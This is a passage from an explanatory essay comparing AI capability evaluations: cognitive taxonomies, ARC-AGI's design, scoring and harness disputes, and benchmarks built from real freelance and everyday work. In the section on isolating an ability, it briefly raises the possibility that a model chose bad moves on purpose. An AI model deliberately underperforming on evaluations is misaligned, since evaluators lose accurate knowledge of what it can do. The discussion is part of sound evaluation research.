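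Turn Bench has eight variants with 100 scenarios each, but only five people tested the games. All five found even the harder set, a simplified Pokemon battle, quite trivial. This suggests that the games aren't unreasonable, but five people are too few to place a model on the human distribution, which the DeepMind protocol requires.

zxsimon also considered betting games as a way to measure metacognition. A model can easily say that it is 80% confident, but the number may have no effect on what it does next. A bet tests whether it does. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $3 and declining to answer costs nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect to win p − 3(1 − p) dollars by answering, which is positive only if p is above 75%. By varying the stakes, an evaluator can find the point at which the model starts to decline, and from that its implied confidence.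 The calculation assumes that the model cares only about its expected winnings. If it is cautious about losses, it will look less confident than it is, and the game will have measured its attitude to risk as well as its self-knowledge.

### Averages and weakest abilities

Suppose two systems are scored from 0 to 100 on ten abilities. System A scores 70 on all ten, while System B scores 7 on memory and 77 on the other nine. Both average 70, so a ranking by average would show a tie.

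The tied scores hide System B's weak memory, which matters more for some kinds of work than others. If each job draws on four of the ten abilities, chosen at random, 40% of jobs will need memory, and if each draws on eight, 80% will. Long jobs probably draw on more abilities than short ones, so the weakness will probably matter most in the long jobs that people want to hand over to agents. System B is still the better choice for jobs that don't need memory.

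Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. Their total score fits this comparison poorly because it is a sum, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 out of 100 with zero for long-term memory storage, and that its "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores as well as the total.

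The lowest score, 70 for System A and 7 for System B, shows System B's weakness. But it doesn't reflect the other nine scores, so a system that scored 7 on all ten abilities would tie with System B. It also doesn't reflect the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The total more than doubled and the number of domains at zero fell from four to one, but the lowest score was zero for both models.

A minimum is also sensitive to chance. If each of System A's scores has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest of the ten will be about 62 on average, even though its abilities are equally strong. An evaluator looking for a bottleneck would therefore always seem to find one. Retesting the lowest-scoring ability with new items would remove most of this error.

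A compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It leaves System A at 70 and lowers System B to about 61. But a single zero makes the whole result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie again. Someone deciding what to fix has little reason to combine the ten scores, because a single number doesn't show which abilities are weak.

### Do human abilities fit machines?

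Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another, and AI systems need not differ in the same ways. Almost anyone who can do multivariable calculus can also remember a short list the next day, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that on-the-spot reasoning may not predict performance on other cognitive tests in AI as strongly as it does in people. They therefore weight every domain equally and treat a reasoning test as a measure of reasoning, not of overall intelligence. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition don't matter for AI systems and that these systems have abilities people lack. They call their taxonomy a starting point and classify what a system can accomplish without assuming that it works like a brain.

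These replies are good enough if the question is whether a system can do what people can do, because it then doesn't matter how its abilities are organised internally. They are less convincing if a short test has to stand in for a broad ability. A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from ten minutes of puzzles because people who solve them can usually do many related things. If a model can reorder a list of digits but loses track of a household budget, the digit test has measured only its ability to handle digits.

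Even if AI systems' scores on different abilities rise and fall together, as people's do, that doesn't show that one ability depends on another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which a variety of capabilities correlated strongly with the amount of computing used in training, so the scores may rise together because models with more training do better at nearly everything.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. It tested 50 language models on 258 psychology experiments and compared their average answers with those of the human participants. The measure for each experiment was R², which is 1 when the two sets of averages rise and fall in perfect step. The best models reached 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on videos, while comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave 0.93 and 0.92. Larger and newer models answered more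 like people, but they improved much more slowly on this measure than on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

This measures how closely a model's responses resemble people's, not how capable the model is. Many of the experiments have no right answer, such as those that ask who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident. Where people make systematic errors, a model could score lower by reasoning better than they do. The results therefore can't be used to build a profile of a model's cognitive abilities, and they don't prove that machine abilities divide up differently from ours. But they make it risky to assume that a psychological test works the same way on a model as on a person.

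Wu and colleagues also built software that the DeepMind protocol needs. It turns one specification into a web experiment for people and a prompt for models, so both get closely matched instructions and choices. Converting an existing experiment takes about an hour.

### Isolating an ability

A test can also fail because it requires more than the ability it is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the abilities they test overlap. For example, a system needs vision, hearing and working memory to understand a film.

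GPT-4 could not process images or sound in the tests, so it scored zero in the visual and auditory domains. Because of this overlap, it also lost the eight of ten working memory points that depended on sounds, images or both. It earned the remaining two points, which tested working memory with text. Someone who saw only the domain score of 2 out of 10 might wrongly conclude that GPT-4 couldn't remember a short list. In total, the inability to process images and sound lowered its score by 28 points.

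Even a simple game may not show which ability a model lacks. In one of the Turn Bench battles, the model Qwen3-30B found its best creature for the fight on the third turn, but then spent about ten turns retrying the others. By the time it settled on the best one, the rules had reversed, and it didn't adapt. zxsimon suggests that the model lacked both the working memory to remember what had worked and the flexibility to respond to the change. Either could be right, and one game can't show how much each contributed.

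Pairs of tests that differ in only one respect are more informative. If a system can answer questions about a story in the same session but not in a new one, the evaluator can rule out poor reading and attribute the failure to storage. One version of the Qwen3-30B game could show the results of earlier turns on screen. If the model still failed, forgetting those results would be an unlikely cause. Burnell and colleagues' demand for varied formats serves a similar purpose, since a weakness that appears in pictures, text and multiple-choice questions is unlikely to come from the format.

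A score may also understate what a model can do. zxsimon wondered whether models were choosing bad moves on purpose, and argues that every score reflects both the model's ability and how well the prompt brings it out. The proposed remedy is to test each model with a range of prompts. This would help if a prompt was clumsy, but much less if the model was underperforming on purpose.

### When tools stand in for an ability

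AI systems can compensate for poor memory with workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A developer can put an entire codebase into a model's context window, the text it can consider at once, so that it doesn't have to remember the code from one day to the next. A search tool can make up for facts that the model recalls unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds make AI systems seem more general than they are. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and don't scale to jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience, and that a search tool retrieves facts without giving the model a memory of its own experience.

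They therefore switch off external tools for tests of memory. But they let the system search the internet in their test of current affairs, presumably because a model has no other way to know about events after its training.

Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. Even if the parts were separable, a result for the bare model would be weak evidence about the product people use. The human brain also has specialised parts, and nobody tests them one at a time to judge how intelligent a person is.

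They acknowledge that this has a drawback. A model would appear to become more intelligent whenever someone wrote a better scaffold for it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. A test of historical knowledge would measure only web searching if the system could look up the answers. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure historical knowledge, because the people can now look up the answers too.

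An agent's score for memory storage, the best-known weakness in the Hendrycks profile, could depend on whether evaluators count its tools as part of the system. For example, an agent might write notes to a file at the end of each session and read them at the start of the next. If evaluators count the file as an external tool and remove it, the agent may score zero for storage. The DeepMind approach treats the file as part of the system and measures how well the agent keeps track of information, so the same agent might do very well.

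Evaluators can run the test both with and without notes, and the difference will show how much the notes help. A developer trying to improve the model needs the score without notes, while a customer needs the score with them. Evaluators can check whether note-taking is good enough by making the jobs longer and seeing whether the notes stop helping. If the notes still help, the lack of storage in the model itself doesn't limit it much on those jobs, even if it makes the model less like a person.

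### Where to draw the lines

The two taxonomies each have ten parts but divide cognition differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval as three separate domains. The DeepMind taxonomy, by Burnell and colleagues, has a single faculty for memory, makes learning a separate faculty, and puts working memory under executive functions. It also has a faculty each for metacognition, attention and social cognition. The Hendrycks exam gives two points for understanding other people's beliefs, under reasoning, and has no domain for metacognition, although one part penalises invented facts. Speed makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, but the DeepMind taxonomy excludes it on the grounds that it depends partly on hardware and networks.

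Akinrele and colleagues instead sort the weaknesses of current systems into five groups: keeping track of a changing state, pursuing goals, monitoring oneself, interacting with an environment, and learning. They drew these groups from the AI literature, so the groups reflect the problems that AI researchers have worked on.

How a test divides ability into domains can change a system's score even if the system stays the same. Suppose we merge the three memory domains in the Hendrycks exam into one and weight the resulting eight domains equally. GPT-5 earned 8 of the 30 points for memory, or 27%. Its total would rise from 57% to about 65%, and GPT-4's from 27% to about 29%. GPT-5's lowest domain score would be the 27% for memory, just below its 30% for speed, so an evaluator who looked only at the domain scores would no longer see that it scored zero for memory storage.

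Finer divisions guard against this, but any taxonomy will show more weaknesses if it is split finely enough. GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning, for avoiding invented facts and for adapting to an unannounced rule change, a skill that Hendrycks and colleagues relate to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The list alone doesn't show which of these weaknesses limits the system in practice.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their weights are one of many possible configurations, and Burnell and colleagues expect to revise their taxonomy as AI systems develop abilities that don't fit it. A low score on a particular test is therefore more reliable evidence than the total score, which depends on the weights, or the name of the domain, which depends on the taxonomy. For example, GPT-5 couldn't recall in a new session what it had learned in an earlier one, and that finding holds under any taxonomy.

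### From the test to the job

The case for targeted benchmarks also depends on the claim that a weakness on the test causes failures at work. Burnell and colleagues find this plausible, expecting a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated interactions with people. But they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and they want deployment tests alongside cognitive ones.

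zxsimon is more doubtful. Psychologists have spent decades comparing people's test results with their performance at work, and there is little comparable research on language models. The further a test is from the job, the weaker the case for expecting one to predict the other. zxsimon thinks a good evaluation should either closely match the intended use or give stable results across many prompts and contexts, and concedes that Turn Bench does neither.

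Developers can test whether a weak ability causes a failure by changing that ability and leaving the rest alone. They could give the conference-booking agent a better memory, confirm the improvement on the short test, and run the two-week job again. If the double bookings stop, poor memory was causing them. If they continue, the short test is still a sound test of memory, but the evaluator's explanation of the failure was wrong. A correlation between test scores and job success would be less direct evidence, because newer models tend to do better at both.

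## ARC-AGI as a targeted benchmark over time

The designers of ARC-AGI tried in 2019, 2025 and 2026 to isolate something that people find easy and AI systems can't do. Each time, developers have closed most of the gap. If targeted benchmarks find real bottlenecks, the systems that learned to pass these tests should also have improved at other tasks.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

People often judge AI systems by their skill at a particular task, such as playing a board game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He proposed instead measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for.

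Suppose one person masters a new card game in three hands and another needs three hundred. They end up equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently. If the first had already played a nearly identical game for years, though, we could conclude little about who is more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency but accepts that efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

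Chollet's idea leads to the design rule that tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version, every puzzle is unique, and untrained people can solve it using only basic knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. If a model that knows far more facts than most people fails such a puzzle, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

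### From puzzles to games

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule, which differs from puzzle to puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. One rule, mentioned in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure. Suppose the first pair begins with a red square, a blue line and a green dot, and ends with only the square. In the second pair, a large L-shape remains and two smaller shapes disappear. The solver then receives a grid with five shapes and has to produce a grid containing only the largest.

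ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but required longer chains of reasoning. For example, a puzzle might require the solver to keep the largest shape and then drop it to the bottom of the grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need an average of about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. One of them, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A person sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and a model receives the same grid as text. ARC Prize tells the model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

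A player might start by pressing each key to see what moves, then guess what ends the level and plan how to get there. The first level is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra handled the game tu93 when it could also write code. The model wrote a program to navigate the maze, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

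ARC Prize says the games in ARC-AGI-3 test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. A player can lose by being bad at any of the four, so the benchmark is less targeted than a test of memory or attention alone.

### Scoring by the number of actions

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. If h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions, the level score is:

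S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent scores zero on any level it doesn't finish. The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%, the figure used here.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If l is the number of a level, then:

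E = min(Σ l over completed levels / Σ l over all levels, Σ (l × S) / Σ l)

The benchmark score is the average of the game scores. Suppose an agent finishes four of the five levels in a game:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 6.25% | 4 | 0.25 |
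| 5 | 30 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The agent earns 4 of the 15 points, or about 27%. If it had finished the same four levels at the human pace, it would have scored 67%. Squaring the ratio penalises agents that try moves blindly until something works, but it also makes a low score easy to misread, because an agent that completed every level with three times as many actions as the baseline would score only 11%.

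Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The score also doesn't account for training, so an agent that had practised on a million similar games would look like a fast learner. Chollet's objection about buying skill with training data therefore applies to his own benchmark, unless the games are unlike anything in that data.

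### What the human baselines mean

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested over 400 people in person in San Diego, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and that the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people solved. So each puzzle can be solved by some people, but a typical person can't solve them all. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discusses cases in which only two to five of nine people found the intended solution.

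For ARC-AGI-3, 486 members of the public in San Francisco made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

At launch, the human baseline for each ARC-AGI-3 level was the second-best player's number of actions. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median among players who completed the level, because a single lucky run could distort the old baseline, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and 0.50% after rescoring.

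The new baseline still excludes everyone who failed to complete the level, so an average person should score well below 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used the official gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is consistent with how ARC Prize built the baseline.

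### The record

| Version | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
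| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are for ARC Prize's provider-neutral setup, and the 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table. According to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes, the o3 figure on ARC-AGI-1 is for a model that OpenAI had trained on the public training puzzles, and a version that used 172 times as much computing scored 87.5%.

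### What closed each gap

ARC-AGI-1 showed that language models couldn't adapt to tasks they hadn't seen. Models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, but their scores hardly changed. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes the later jump in scores to reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also credits the same advance with making coding agents commercially successful.

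This is the best evidence that an ARC-AGI benchmark revealed a real bottleneck, because a new method removed a weakness that larger models alone had not. But gains elsewhere were uneven. According to the same paper, reasoning models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, conditions that coding meets much better than, say, managing a team. The paper infers that their reasoning, unlike people's, remains tied to what they know.

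ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to expose weakness in multi-step reasoning. Models improved partly through more and better reasoning, and ARC Prize attributes some of the improvement to refinement, in which a system repeatedly revises its answer, in its review of 2025. It also thinks that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that they needed to adapt less. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although the prompt had neither mentioned ARC-AGI nor explained the colours. This shows that the model had seen the format before, but not how much of its score came from that familiarity.

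Specialised systems show how much skill developers can gain by building for one benchmark. Cognizant's lab trained a small model from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version, roughly what o3 had scored on a private set, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program with no neural network solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

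*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Cognizant's result supports this objection, at least for ARC-AGI-1, since nobody would call that model generally intelligent. A high score from a general-purpose model that hadn't trained on the puzzles would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence, but outsiders usually can't check a model's training data.

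With ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried to make such training less useful. Most of the benchmark is private, and the private games differ from the 25 public ones. The foundation also excluded scaffolds built for the test, and it had good evidence for doing so. A scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

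ARC Prize also takes the first of those results as proof that reading the grids isn't what limits models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) says the opposite in its subtitle, that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. The Duke result shows only that the model could read that one game well enough to win, so converting rows of text into shapes may still have been the difficulty in others.

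When Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. However, Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that targeted training could explain part of the gain. It cites results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

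Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. If the gain on ARC-AGI-3 had come mainly from a better general ability to learn new games, it should have carried over to Witness more fully. The results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether that model's gains are equally narrow.

### Right answers from unintended rules

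A model can solve a puzzle without learning the rule the puzzle's designer intended. Suppose the intended rule is "keep the largest shape", and the largest shape in every example is red. A model that infers "keep the red shape" will still get the right answer if the largest shape in the new grid is also red.

Melanie Mitchell and colleagues designed a study to detect this, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 160 simpler puzzles sorted by concept, such as counting or completing a shape. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) notes that it is easier to see what a solver is getting wrong in ConceptARC, because each puzzle focuses on one or a few concepts, while an ARC-AGI puzzle may combine several. Mitchell and colleagues gave models each puzzle as text or as an image and asked for both the output grid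 and a written rule. They then judged by hand whether each rule, written by a model or a person, was the intended one, a different one that still worked, or wrong.

Written rules can reveal differences that accuracy can't, because "keep the red shape" and "keep the largest shape" can earn the same score. But the rule a model or person writes may not describe how they found the answer.

Testing the rule on more grids avoids this problem. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) describes software that generates thousands of new puzzles, each with ten test grids. A solver that relies on the color red should fail on any grid where the largest shape is blue. Even the best model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) is motivated by the same concern, that near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 may not mean a model has learned a rule it can reuse.

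The 24% figure doesn't prove that models learned the wrong rule on the other 76%. A model that learned the right rule but made a careless mistake on 13% of grids, independently each time, would get all ten right only 25% of the time (0.87¹⁰). The pattern of errors would help distinguish the two explanations, because careless mistakes should be scattered, while a rule about redness should fail on exactly the grids where colour and size disagree.

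### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private set of 55 games. The difference came from using two harnesses (ARC Prize's word for scaffolds), which handled the model's memory differently.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its models reason privately before they act, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method it calls compaction. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

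The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were fair, unlike scaffolds built for the benchmark. OpenAI's claim to have beaten Opus 5 was weaker than it looked, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the private ones, which are harder.

By September, ARC Prize was using two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model from any company carries forward only the visible notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra meant preserved private reasoning and compaction.

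| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings. At maximum effort, the difference due to the harness is 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

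Astra failed games on the Standard harness because it had trouble carrying what it had worked out from one move to the next. It was able to explore, infer goals and plan, since it could complete nearly every game on the Provider Adapter. For earlier models, memory was only part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's settings was still below the estimated human average on the easier public games.

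The Provider Adapter score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn these games. People remember their own thoughts between moves, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that the human testers didn't have. The Standard score is better for following progress over time and comparing companies, although its identical interface may handicap a model trained to reason privately more than one that puts most of its thinking into its replies. That might explain why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, if it wrote more useful notes when it couldn't think in private.

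### Saturation and general intelligence

OpenAI claims that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, citing its 99.9% score. This is correct for the Provider Adapter, where there is almost nothing left to gain. On the Standard harness, Astra was still 37 points short of a perfect score, so that version of the test could still separate it from a better model.

ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its criterion for AGI is that a system can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 covers only a narrow sample of those skills. ARC Prize concedes that the games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, which Astra hasn't done.

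The foundation says it made clear at launch that saturating the test wouldn't prove AGI. But Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* shows that others understood the launch differently. Chollet claimed at the time only that rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI.

Astra met the benchmark's standard for efficiency. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and Kamradt said it had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Accuracy scores on the first two versions also didn't reflect efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a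 thousand.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger already call a test of open-ended innovation ARC-AGI-4. That test would be much harder to score, because counting moves works only when the winning condition is defined in advance.

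## Fixed benchmarks made from real work

Evaluators can bring a fixed benchmark closer to actual use by taking its tasks from jobs people have done or help they have asked for. Since 2025, researchers and companies have built several benchmarks this way, and their top scores range from about 16% to 80%. Someone who saw only the highest or lowest score might conclude that agents can do most jobs or hardly any.

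### Freelance projects

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to test whether progress on research benchmarks translates into economic value. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the tasks come from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The researchers collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each includes a written brief, the input files, the work the freelancer delivered, and the time and price. The median project took 11.5 hours, but some very long jobs raised the mean to 28.9. The projects call for documents, audio, video, 3D models and engineering drawings.

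Human experts grade the results because no automated system can reliably tell whether, for example, an architectural plan is correct. Three reviewers compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At launch, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.) Better models account for only part of the gain, because the three newer models also had stronger scaffolds, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital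 Labor Automation*. The margin of error on 15.8% is about 4.6 points either way. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are only five projects apart, which could easily be chance.

A person's likely score is unclear. If two equally good freelancers did the same job, reviewers would sometimes judge the second one's work worse than the first's, so a system as good as these professionals might still score well below 100%. Work that falls just short of passing also adds nothing to the automation rate. Among the failures Scale Labs analysed at launch, 45.6% involved amateurish work and 35.7% incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early. A client might have been able to use some of this work.

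The standard setup also limits an agent to $30 per project, while the median project cost $200. That limit is sensible for measuring cheap automation, but an evaluator who wanted to measure the best an agent can do would spend more.

### Assignments from professionals

GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, covers a wider range of office work. The conference poster *GDPval* describes 1,320 tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. An expert in the occupation writes each task, and experts then say in writing which of two outputs they prefer. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a blind comparison between a model's work and a professional's, which makes it harder for graders to mark work down for coming from a machine.

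A GDPval win rate can't be read as the share of jobs that a model can do, because it measures which work experts prefer, not whether they would accept it. An expert may prefer a model's report even though neither report is usable, or turn down a perfectly good one when the professional's is slightly better.

APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. The agent works with a large collection of files, and an AI judge marks its output against a rubric (a list of criteria). Koc and colleagues note that the benchmark's published measure is how often an agent succeeds in all eight runs, a much stricter standard than average success.

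Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, used scripts to grade Agents' Last Exam as much as possible. They asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, which had often taken days or weeks, and turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. By their count, GDPval covers 16 of those fields and the RLI covers 14. Many scripts check a basic requirement before they measure quality. In a manufacturing task, for example, a script may first check whether the cutting tool would hit something it shouldn't. If it would, the agent gets zero, however accurate the rest of its work is.

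OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, got full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks with GPT-5.5. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got full marks on 22.0% with Claude Fable 5. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* quotes Sun as saying that the researchers built the exam to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The results are evidence that agents had not done so by mid-2026, but they predate GPT-6 Astra and can't show what agents will do by the end of 2027.

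The figure of one in four also depends on the mix of tasks. Codex passed 38.1% of the 67 easiest tasks, which Sun and colleagues say current agents can partly complete. It passed none of the 38 hardest, on which most agents score zero. Sun and colleagues report that the public tasks are representative of the whole collection, but the collection depends on which projects experts chose to submit and which ones a script could grade.

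### Everyday requests

OpenAI announced LifeVal in November 2026 to measure help with everyday life, such as shopping, childcare and government forms. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that the company surveyed around 4,000 people about what they wanted from an assistant. About 100 users then wrote the tasks and rubrics and supplied the personal context. They had to show they knew what a good answer looked like. For example, someone proposing a financial planning task should have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

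GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move and 98% on organising volunteers before a flood. A family either has a suitable kindergarten or doesn't, so a score like 93.1% suggests that OpenAI gives partial credit or averages over several attempts. The overall score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Astra finishes four errands out of five.

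OpenAI says it has used LifeVal over the past year to measure and improve its models (announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal*, 2026). Some of the gain may therefore come from work on these particular tasks. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has not released the full task set, the scoring code or the margins of error (IT之家, *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*). For now, LifeVal is better evidence of what people want help with than of how much the models help them.

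Koc and colleagues built ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks on which leading agents fail about four times in ten. They started with about 10.5 million requests from people who had agreed to share their use of AI assistants. Software grouped similar requests, and a model wrote a typical scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers then built workspaces around scenarios. The workspaces had a median of 188 files, some of them out of date or deliberately misleading. Two senior reviewers had to approve each finished task.

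In one task, the agent has to choose a dinner party restaurant that everybody can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that someone has hired it for the evening. Another restaurant has a table, but at the more distant of its two branches.

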